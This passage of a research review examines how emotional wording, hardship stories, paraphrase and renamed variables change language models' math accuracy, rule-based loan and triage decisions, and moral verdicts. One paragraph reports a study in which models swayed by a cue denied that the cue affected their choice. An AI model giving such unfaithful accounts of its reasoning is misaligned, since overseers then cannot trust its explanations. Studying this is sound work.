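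They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to predict what kind of text produced it. The probes recognized emotional versions almost perfectly. This shows that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it when doing arithmetic. A probe might succeed just by detecting words such as "ugh".

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested that possibility with 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a small urn. Probes distinguished these scenes from neutral ones perfectly in all six models. They identified the specific emotion slightly less accurately than in texts with emotion words. Models can therefore register emotional content without emotion words, which fits Dokme and colleagues' explanation of why the gross but neutral problems did harm.

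*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found that emotions are arranged similarly inside a model across datasets and five languages, and that the main direction of difference runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so such representations are not limited to small open models.

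Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) link emotional tone to accuracy in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*. They had three language models write factual questions about passages from old books, with 1,600 questions for neutral passages and 1,600 for each of eight emotional tones. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 48 percent of the questions about neutral passages, but 31 percent for angry passages and at most 39 percent for any other emotional tone.

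The researchers then studied the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word's processing draws on every other word. One classifier, given only these weights, identified a passage's tone 86 percent of the time. Another predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUC of 0.75. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model tended to answer correctly when attention from the words containing the answer was concentrated on a few other words.

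These results don't show that the tone caused the wrong answers, because each tone had different passages and questions. The neutral passages averaged 177 words and those in other tones averaged between 44 and 77, and length affects how attention spreads. The questions may also differ in difficulty, since human annotators gave the expected answer to 47 percent of the questions about neutral passages and 37 percent of those about angry ones. *TEMPER* avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same question, but its hidden-state results are still correlations. Emotional wording could separately move the hidden state and make the problem harder to read.

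Researchers can test for causation by steering a model, which means changing its hidden state without changing the text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the condition all agreed that steering a model toward joy or anger gave its output that tone. The text stayed fluent with joy but became garbled profanity with anger. A model in that state would also fail at arithmetic, but that failure would be little evidence of how it handles an angry user.

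Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, applied steering to reasoning. They looked for features inside Qwen3-8B that changed when the same task came with a different emotional label. They then added the corresponding direction d to the hidden state h at the model's 17th layer:

h′ = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength of the push. With the prompt fixed, different emotional settings changed the model's accuracy, and some improved it. Accuracy did not steadily rise or fall as the emotion got stronger. These results are more direct evidence than a probe can give that an emotional signal can affect reasoning. They don't show that a problem worded with anger or disgust produces a signal of the same kind and strength, and a push of equal size in an unrelated direction might also change accuracy.

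The Elvis problem could be used for a more direct test. Researchers could give Qwen-2.5-3B the disgusted version, remove the disgust signal from the model's hidden state, and see whether the answer returns to 54. They could also add that signal while the model processes the calm version and see whether it answers 234. Removing or adding an unrelated signal of equal size should leave both answers unchanged. Dokme and colleagues leave the search for the layers and attention patterns involved to future work.

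## Emotional appeals in rule-based and moral decisions

People also use emotional language to influence decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or whose side to take in a quarrel. Chun and Elkins tested whether such appeals change a model's decision when a written rule settles the case. In one case, someone applies to refinance a mortgage, which the rules allow only if the applicant's credit score is at least 680.

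| Version | Credit score | Change | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | 672 | Adds a vivid story about unstable housing and personal danger | Deny |
| Neutral | 672 | Adds a passage of about the same length on a botanical garden | Deny |
| New evidence | 700 | Raises the score | Approve |

The hardship story doesn't raise the applicant's score, so a model that follows the rule should still deny the application.

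### Nine cases with written rules

The benchmark has nine cases, three each about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. Each case has hardship, neutral and new-evidence prompts, written at three levels of intensity and in two styles, eloquent and fragmented ("Please help. Very bad time."). That makes 18 versions of each case and 162 prompts in total. Chun and Elkins ran each hardship and neutral prompt 20 times on eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and got 16,564 usable decisions.

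Models approved requests 0.1 percentage points less often with emotional text than with neutral text (95 percent interval: −1.7 to +1.4). A decision to treat a patient first counts as an approval. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. Decisions differed in 2.9 percent of matched pairs; 88 changed toward approval and 106 away from it.

Chun and Elkins express the size of the effect as Cohen's h, which compares two approval rates p₁ and p₂:

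h = 2 · arcsin(√p₁) − 2 · arcsin(√p₂)

The reported effect size (Cohen's h) is 0.003. The models approved about 35 percent of requests, and from that baseline an h of 0.003 is a change of about 0.14 percentage points. An h of 0.3 would raise the approval rate to about 50 percent.

They also calculate a Bayes factor of 18.7, which means the results were 18.7 times as probable if emotional text has no effect as they were if it has an effect of roughly the size reported for people. The factor falls to 6.2 when the comparison is with small effects and rises to 62.5 when it is with very large ones, so the data are strong evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. The interval is easier to interpret, and it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

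The new-evidence prompts, which served as a positive control, produced the right decision 82.2 percent of the time. The rate was at least 97 percent for loans and triage, but only 44 and 55 percent for two of the grade appeals. The lack of an emotional effect in those two appeals is weaker evidence of robustness, because the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

The original prompts told the models to ignore personal stories, so the result might show only that models obey that instruction. Chun and Elkins varied the experiment to test this and other explanations. The table shows how much the emotional text changed approvals in each variation.

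| Change to the experiment | Effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rules against stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answers in ordinary prose instead of a fixed format | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Unfamiliar thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
| Two reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
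| Stories that another model wrote to be more persuasive | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Borderline cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Chun and Elkins describe most of them as within the 3-point margin, but this is true only of the estimates. Every interval extends beyond the margin, so none of the variations passes the equivalence test on its own.

One borderline case may be an exception. A student had finished 40 percent of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether this was "substantial progress". Emotional text raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, with increases of 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Chun and Elkins treat this as a result to investigate further, because the interval for the average includes zero (−1.5 to +17.9) and the effect was the largest among many comparisons.

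Adding an instruction to approve the request regardless of the rules did change the models' decisions, raising the approval rate from 34 to 85 percent. Seven of the eight models largely complied, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the instruction.

Chun and Elkins later added five immigration cases, in which emotional text raised approvals by an average of 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. The increase is statistically significant but well within the 3-point margin. Nearly all of it came from one of the eight models, Llama-3-8B, whose approvals rose by 6.1 points. Stories of torture in a case about a late asylum application changed no model's approval rate.

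### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins conclude that emotional text affects these models about 100 times less than it affects people. But their figures for people, h = 0.3 to 0.8, come from other studies, most of which didn't test emotional stories. Many tested whether people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss, such as lives saved or lives lost.

The closest human comparison is a review of 48 studies in which jurors were told to disregard inadmissible evidence. But that evidence might bear on the defendant's guilt, whereas a hardship story can't raise a score from 672 to 680. Nobody has given the nine cases to people or asked people to rate how moving the stories are. A loan officer who only had to compare two numbers might also deny the application nearly every time.

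Posner and Saran (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 U.S. federal judges. In one version the defendant regrets the violence and works for reconciliation, and in another he ridicules the court. His attitude has no bearing on the legal question. The judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant, but GPT-4o did not. Law students in the same experiment were also less influenced by sympathy than the judges.

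A later experiment shows that judges don't always respond to sympathy. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident case that other researchers had given to 61 federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law applied, a choice that could cost one side $500,000. Some versions made the injured passenger more sympathetic, and others the driver. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the sympathetic side. GPT-5 applied the correct law every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. The effect of an emotional appeal on people therefore depends on the task, so a ratio based on other tasks may not apply to the loan case.

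### Judgments of everyday conflicts

Models are less consistent when they have to decide who is to blame in a personal conflict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or said that they couldn't tell.

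Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited the dilemmas in three ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person or removed the forum's characteristic language. Persuasive edits added a remark such as "I feel like I messed up here." The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed and each model's noise floor.

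| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more often than rerunning the original text did. However, their noise floor, the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the original didn't all agree, is too high because they compared only a single verdict on each edited version with the majority of those three runs. A fourth run of the original would differ from that majority less often than the three runs differ among themselves. Surface edits probably did change some verdicts, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

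The effect of point of view is much larger, but some of it may come from changes in content or instructions. In one original dilemma, the narrator's ex gave them a gaming chair and told them to keep it after the breakup. The third-person excerpt calls the ex a "partner" and doesn't mention the breakup, which could affect who should have the chair. Two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas and judged that all kept the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can change how responsible someone seems. They also say they adapted the evaluation prompt to each format, which could have affected the results. On unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts.

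The persuasive remarks are the closest to an emotional appeal, and they sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. In one dilemma, the narrator questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was wrong. When the edited version instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all dilemmas, remarks like this increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

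Models have been more stable on other moral tests. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Placing an unrelated, sometimes emotional, short story before a case changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on the content of those features. This result doesn't contradict the changes in verdicts, because a model could identify the same features and weigh them differently.

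### Emotional pressure and the effect of reasoning

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested more direct pressure in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, presented at ICML. They asked models from five families to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. They then added a cue in favor of one group and, in a separate run, the same cue in favor of the other. The emotional cue was "It would make me really happy if you favored" that group. Other cues stated the user's preference, cited a survey or showed three examples in which the smaller group had been saved.

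On average, adding a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15.0 points. The change was 17.7 points on questions about social stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeat runs without a cue differed by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so chance can't explain these changes. The averages include all seven types of cue, so they don't measure the effect of emotion alone.

Blandfort and colleagues also compared the models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, user preferences and role-play by an average of 65 percent in the life-and-death choices, but by only 5 to 26 percent on the stereotype questions. On both tests, it more than tripled the effect of examples. In their written reasoning, the models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow, which may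 explain the difference.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain what influenced its choice. Some cues significantly moved a model's choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. In 78 percent of the sampled trials where this happened, the model identified the cue when asked but denied that it had affected the choice.

### Why the loan and the quarrel differ

The results probably differ partly because the loan case has an explicit rule. The model only has to compare the applicant's score with the threshold, whereas no rule determines how much blame a man deserves for questioning his girlfriend's choice of tea. A loan decision is easier to influence when there is no fixed threshold. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B's approval rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for applications in fluent English than for the same applications with language errors.

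But a vague rule doesn't always make a model easy to influence. In some versions of the car accident case, GPT-5 had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. It still gave the legally correct answer every time, perhaps because the court decisions supplied with the case showed how to apply that standard.

A checkable answer may also matter because it makes the model more certain. A small push that is invisible in a clear case can have a large effect in a close one. Suppose an emotional appeal adds 0.5 to the log-odds of approval, where p is the probability of approval:

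log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

An emotional appeal that raises a model's approval rate from 50 to 62 percent in a borderline case would raise it from 0.1 percent to less than 0.2 percent in a clear one. The near-zero effect that Chun and Elkins found could therefore mean that the models give no weight to emotion, or that they give it some weight but most of the cases are too clear for it to change the decisions noticeably.

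Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results fit the second explanation. Verdicts changed more often on dilemmas where the model had already been inconsistent across repeat runs. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party. Chun and Elkins's borderline triage case could have tested the explanation directly, since models gave the patient priority 74 percent of the time. Emotional text lowered that rate by 0.6 points, but the interval (−11 to +11) is too wide to be useful.

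The texts also differ in how much evidence they contain. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to have no bearing on the decision. But a narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives new information about their own behavior, which a model may be right to consider. If the model changes its verdict after such a remark, that doesn't show it has been manipulated.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give models the same applicant, with a score of 672, under two sets of instructions. One would require a score of at least 680, and the other would ask the model to judge whether the applicant is likely to repay the loan. Researchers would test each set with a hardship story that reveals a loss of income and, separately, with an equally emotional story that doesn't.

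### When an answer should change

Emotional text sometimes bears on a decision, so the right goal is selective invariance. If R(x) stands for the facts in prompt x that are relevant to the decision, a selectively invariant model meets two conditions:

- If R(x′) = R(x), its decision stays the same.
- If R(x′) differs from R(x) in a way that calls for a different decision, its decision changes accordingly.

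Chun and Elkins's emotional and neutral prompts test the first condition, and their new-evidence prompts test the second.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to moral advice. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should normally go, but not after learning that their child has had a medical emergency. In 48,000 simulated conversations, four leading models mostly changed their advice when the user raised a relevant new fact, and did not change it in response to remarks about the weather. But reversing the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases. Writing the new remarks in capital letters had no effect, though capital letters are a weak test of emotional language.

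Deciding which facts belong in R(x) is harder, because the same story can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. For example, an applicant might write that their car has broken down, they can't afford to repair it, and they have lost most of their shifts at work.

| Decision | How the story should count |
|---|---|
| Loan with a fixed credit score threshold | Not at all |
| Loan based on the ability to repay | Possibly against the applicant, who has lost income |
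| Emergency help with rent | Possibly in the applicant's favor, because it shows need |

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) uses similar requests for help with rent. The versions give different causes for the same hardship, such as an accident or an engine problem that the applicant had put off checking. People may reasonably disagree about whether the cause should affect a model's answer.

Distress raises the same problem in medicine. Chun and Elkins's triage rules give priority to patients with low oxygen, an abnormal heart rate, new confusion or unresponsiveness, but not to patients who are distressed without such signs. Under those rules, a patient with normal readings who says "I feel like I'm going to die" should wait. But a sudden sense of doom can be a symptom of a heart attack, so a model that ignored it in a real emergency room could miss one. A test of tone alone would need both versions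 of the patient's message to report the same symptoms with the same severity. Clinical studies of patients' own wording have this problem too.

In the asylum case, the benchmark treats the stories of torture as irrelevant to the filing deadline. But U.S. asylum law can excuse a late application if the effects of past violence caused the delay, so an official who ignored such a story could misapply the law. Chun and Elkins tried to exclude rules with such exceptions, but they acknowledge that an emotional story can still imply that one applies. They also warn that insensitivity to emotion may be undesirable in asylum decisions, disability accommodations and end-of-life care.

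People may disagree about what is relevant even when the law is written down. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error in the car accident case, but they note that some judges may have been using the discretion a flexible standard gives them. Others may have departed from the law because they thought the result would be unjust. If judges are allowed to consider fairness, a model that never departs from the law could be ignoring something relevant.

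## Paraphrase, word choice and sentence structure

Most rewording has nothing to do with emotion. For example, a teacher who reuses an exam problem changes the names and the story so that students can't copy last year's answers. Experiments on such changes provide a baseline for the results on emotional wording.

### School problems with a new story

Kirtane and colleagues made their variants the way a teacher would. They took 130 fairly hard high-school problems, half from MATH and half from old competitions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two variants of every problem, 520 in all, and the researchers checked them by hand. One pair, shortened, looks like this:

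| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both earn a fee per dog. The ratio of their pay would come out the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. Find x (not 0). | Alice owns 16 first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would come out the same if Alice acquired 4y more first editions or if Bob gave her y signed copies. Find y (not 0). |
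| Expected answer | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy fell on the variants for 28 of 34 models, and the average drop across all 34 was 2.5 points. Nvidia's small math model OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell 11.5 points, Qwen3-32B fell 4.4 and GPT-5 fell 0.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2.

With 130 source problems, one problem is worth 0.77 points, which is GPT-5's entire drop. If 8 percent of a model's results change between two versions, a test of this size can reliably detect only a drop of about 7 points. Having four variants of each problem helps, but less than 520 separate problems would. The drop for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B is probably real, but most of the others are too small to interpret individually. Results are uneven even among the Qwen3 models, where the 4-billion-parameter model lost 5.2 points, the 8-billion one gained 1.8, and the 14-billion one lost 1.7. Chance is still unlikely to explain why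 28 of 34 models scored lower, but all 34 answered the same variants, so a few that were faulty or harder than the originals would have lowered most of the scores.

The printed variant is one of the faulty ones. When one of Nate's dogs goes to Denali, Denali has one more dog. When Bob gives Alice a signed copy, she has no more first editions than before. The two texts therefore lead to different equations:

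dogs: (16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x), so x = 5

books: (16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y), so y = 8

A model that reads the variant literally and answers 8 gets no credit. This problem also seems to have influenced the design of the whole benchmark. Kirtane and colleagues tried four kinds of variant on a single problem, apparently this one, and chose the kind that the best models handled worst. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved the original in all five runs, and did the same with a new letter and with library books in place of dogs. They almost always failed the two full rewrites, one about book collectors and one about farmers who each grow a different crop, and both rewrites have the same flaw.

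Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 96.4 percent of the 520 variants, so at most about 19 have a wrong label, unless the model sometimes gave the answer the writer intended despite such an error. Nineteen wrong labels would still be enough to produce a drop of 3 points.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues changed words and sentence structure separately and tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (free-form answers about clinical cases). The table gives the average drop in score and how similar the model rankings were before and after the changes, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch.

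| Task | Loss from synonyms | Loss from structure | τ after synonyms | τ after structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, 0–100) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. The comparison isn't quite even, because the structural edits changed less than the word edits did. They kept the same words and didn't alter subordinate clauses.

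Part of the loss on MMLU may also come from synonyms that damaged terms, as when "Ladder of necessities" replaced Maslow's hierarchy. The 18 models that scored above 60 percent on the original questions had scores ranging from 62 to 86 percent, yet all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Such similar losses suggest that they failed many of the same questions. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points even though it had chosen the synonyms itself. On SQuAD, where the researchers told it to leave the answer text unchanged, the loss was less than half as large, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

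The rankings on MMLU hardly changed. On SQuAD, a τ of 0.87 means about 16 of the 253 pairs of models switched order. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th after the synonym edits, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th after the structural ones. Several models in the middle of the table had started within half a point of each other, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that paraphrasing lowered scores significantly but left rankings relatively stable. Someone choosing between two models with clearly different scores can probably still trust the order.

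Larger models' scores fell more on MMLU after synonym edits (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) and less on SQuAD and AMEGA (−0.47 and −0.67). Part of the MMLU correlation arises because some weak models scored near chance before the edits and had little to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, lost 0.9 points from a starting score of 25.7 percent, about what guessing among four options would give.

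### Competition problems with renamed variables

Tests that only rename variables avoid these doubts about meaning. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and renamed the variables in four ways. A program made the substitutions and rejected any name already in use, so the mathematics can't have changed. For each way, the table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and, as an example, the new names for V, r and h (volume, radius and height) in a problem about a buoy.

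| New names | V, r and h become | Average of 18 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume, radius, altitude | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Unrelated | calendar, monument, daybreak | −2.7 | −4.1 |
| Misleading | surfacearea, perimeterlength, depthvalue | −2.9 | −5.6 |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza, qzxwvtnp, yrklsfhd | −3.2 | −5.4 |

Even strong models lose a few points here, on problems where their scores are well below the maximum. But people would also make more mistakes if a problem used the name "surfacearea" for a volume, and no real user writes like that. The descriptive names are the closest to an ordinary rewording, and they lowered scores only slightly on average.

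Hao and colleagues also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. It lost 3.5 points with descriptive names and 11.8 with garbled ones. Only the second drop was significant (p = 0.02), and it would not be significant after correcting for the five comparisons they made.

A fifth type of variant keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting and the answer, so it is a structural perturbation rather than a paraphrase. The 18 models scored 10 points lower on it on average. Hao and colleagues conclude that strong models' main remaining weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting, not handling new names. They are probably right about which weakness is greater, but many of the new problems are also harder. On the 537 that another model judged as difficult as their originals, scores fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most harmful type of renaming.

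### The same edit in different tasks

Most of these experiments use only one kind of task, but *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same set of edits to six, with about 100 edited examples for each combination of edit and task. GPT-4o made the edits, and people checked them and updated the correct answer where an edit had changed it. The table covers four tasks and gives the average percentage of results that changed, in either direction, for five large models.

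| Edit | Finding whom a pronoun refers to | Finding names in a text | Following instructions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 4.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Capitalization | 4.9 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| Word replaced | 11.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Active to passive | 19.6 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Casual style | 14.6 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 4.0 |

Each task is sensitive to edits that disturb the clues it depends on, so a result from one task doesn't reliably predict the result on another. Capital letters help a model find names. A pronoun often refers to the subject of the previous sentence, and changing "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" changes that subject from Billy to Tommy. Arithmetic doesn't depend much on either clue, and a change in 2 or 3 results out of 100 is close to what Chen and colleagues saw when they reran the same tasks unchanged.

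On GSM8K, the two larger Llama-3.1 models were steadier than the smallest. Averaged over all the edits, 10.8 percent of results changed for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.2 percent for the 70-billion one and 5.5 percent for the 405-billion one. *Same Question, Different Answers* found a similar pattern with full paraphrases of GSM8K problems. The result in the original wording differed from the majority result on 17.7 percent of problems for the smallest Qwen3 model and on 3 to 5 percent for the three largest. Wasi and colleagues, who tested 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms, report losses of 1 to 5 percent for strong models and more than 10 points for smaller ones. Larger models are therefore usually steadier, although the result on MMLU was the opposite.

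### Name swaps, number formats and a look inside the network

Some of the smallest edits produce the highest failure rates. *Fragile Reasoning* tested three small models on GSM8K problems after changing names or reformatting numbers, such as writing "$5" as "5 dollars". The table gives the percentage of all pairs in which the model solved the original problem but failed the edited version. The last column shows how many of 60 such failures a repair inside the network could undo.

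| Model | New names | New number format | Both types | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 | 0 |

The researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token and recorded the first layer at which the two versions led to different predictions. In failed pairs, this happened about two layers earlier than in the others, for example at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 in Mistral-7B.

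The repair is called activation patching. As the model reads the edited problem, the researchers replace its hidden state at one layer, only where the texts differ, with the state from the original problem. If the answer then becomes correct, the failure depended on information at that layer. Patching repaired most failures in Llama-3-8B and almost none in the other two models, so the researchers describe Llama's failures as localized and the others as spread through the network. General corrections, which don't require the original text, repaired at most 12.2 percent of failures in Llama and 5 to 7 percent in the others.

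The failure rates are hard to believe. Mistral-7B reportedly failed 63.1 percent of the problems after reformatting despite having solved the originals, so it must have solved at least 63.1 percent of the originals. Dokme and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56 to 61 percent on GSM8K for a Mistral model of the same size. Even if Mistral-7B solved 75 percent of the originals here, changing "60%" to "60 percent" must have made it fail more than four-fifths of the problems it had solved.

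Larger edits had much smaller effects in other experiments. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, full paraphrases changed the majority result for Qwen2.5-7B on 6.1 percent of problems, in either direction. When Otmakhova and colleagues replaced names and cultural details in GSM8K problems, 8 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's results changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing only the names barely affected scores.

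Scoring is one possible explanation. A model that reads "5 dollars" may write "18 dollars" as its answer, and a strict checker that expects "18" would mark it wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't report accuracy on the original problems or how often a wrong answer became right, either of which would help test this explanation. If many of the failures are scoring errors, the internal analysis traced differences in how the models write their answers rather than errors in reasoning.

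The patching result has a similar problem. In the earliest layers, copying the model's state for the original wording into every position that differs is almost the same as giving the model the original text, so it should repair nearly all failures. It repaired none in Qwen2.5-7B, which may mean that the positions didn't line up, since "5 dollars" and "$5" can split into different numbers of tokens.

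### Why rewording might cause errors

Researchers have suggested three main causes. Models may depend on familiar words, remember the original problems, or misread how the quantities relate.

The renamed Putnam problems are the clearest evidence for the first. Every type of renaming changed the text, but the loss grew from 0.8 points with helpful names to about 3 with misleading or garbled ones. The models evidently used the names as clues to what the quantities were. The synonym results suggest the same, but they are much less reliable because of the damaged terms.

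If memorization were the main cause, scores should fall most on famous problems. In Kirtane and colleagues' test, scores fell by an average of 1.4 points on problems from MATH, which model developers know well, and 3.5 points on other problems. This is weak evidence against memorization, since the other problems are also public and are harder. The small loss from descriptive names is better evidence, because new names should interfere with recalling a memorized text whether or not they are helpful.

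*Same Question, Different Answers* also reports that many wrong answers become right after paraphrasing. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its figures imply that about 5.9 percent of problems went from right to wrong and 4.8 percent from wrong to right. Memorization can't explain the improvements, but it could explain why losses were slightly more common than improvements in 12 of the 13 models. A few faulty paraphrases could also explain that difference.

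Evidence that models misread reworded problems comes mostly from sorting their errors by type. In Dokme and colleagues' sample, about half of the failures on calm paraphrases involved a dropped or misread condition. Some failures after rewording have other causes. Kirtane and colleagues give the example of a lottery problem in which Qwen3-4B found the right pool of numbers in both versions but counted four valid tickets in one and two in the other. They ran the model with some randomness, so it might have made the same mistake on the original wording in another run.

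Hao and colleagues tested explanations more directly by taking renamed problems that four models had failed and giving the models the opening of a solution. An expert's opening helped. The models solved 90 problems only with it and 28 only without it. The opening of a model's own earlier correct solution, rewritten with the new names, made no clear difference. If the models had merely lost track of which name stood for what, their own openings should have helped too. Perhaps many of these problems were near the limit of what the models could do, and the models had found a good approach the first time partly by luck.

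*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) argues that most such tests mix several skills, including arithmetic, common sense and resolving ambiguity, so a wrong final answer doesn't show which skill failed.

### The conflict with TEMPER

Dokme and colleagues report that calm paraphrases caused no systematic loss, which seems to contradict most of the results above. Llama-3.1-8B appears in several of the studies, so its results show how much the findings depend on the test used.

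| Study | Problems | Rewording | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dokme and colleagues | GSM8K | Emotional version turned back into neutral language | −1.4 |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | GSM8K | Full paraphrases, average | −4.9 |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | GSM8K | Full paraphrases, majority vote | −1.1 |
| Kirtane and colleagues | MATH and competitions | New names, story and letters | +2.8 |
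| Kostić and colleagues | MMLU | Synonyms | −8.1 |
| Kostić and colleagues | MMLU | Sentence structure | −2.3 |

The type of rewrite explains part of the conflict. Dokme and colleagues' padded paraphrases are a mild test of rewording, but their neutralized versions are a better one, because a translator wrote them from the emotional text without seeing the original. On GSM8K with the plain prompt, the neutralized versions lowered the open models' scores by 1.2 points on average, nearly as much as they lowered the frontier models' scores. More substantial rewording therefore did some harm in *TEMPER* too.

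In the two studies that used GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B solved about 84 percent of the original problems, but it lost 1.4 points in one study and 4.9 in the other when the problems were paraphrased. Faulty paraphrases probably account for some of the gap. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, people agreed with the automatic filter on only 92.4 percent of the GSM8K pairs they checked, and Thomas and Thomas found errors even in a set that people had reviewed. One bad paraphrase lowers the average but is outvoted by the good ones, which fits the much smaller loss by majority vote. But a majority vote also hides real mistakes on single wordings, so the true loss is probably between 1.1 and 4.9 points.

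A stricter filter also suggests that much of strong models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from doubtful paraphrases. When the researchers kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1-Mini's majority result differed from its original one fell by about half, from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. For Llama-3-8B, a weaker model, the share fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 percent, so that model really is sensitive to wording.

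The effect of rewording also depends on the problem. Strong models lose little accuracy on reworded grade-school arithmetic because the problems are easy for them and everyday words can be replaced with synonyms without changing the meaning. Accuracy falls more when the rewording replaces technical terms or uses misleading names, or when the problems are harder.

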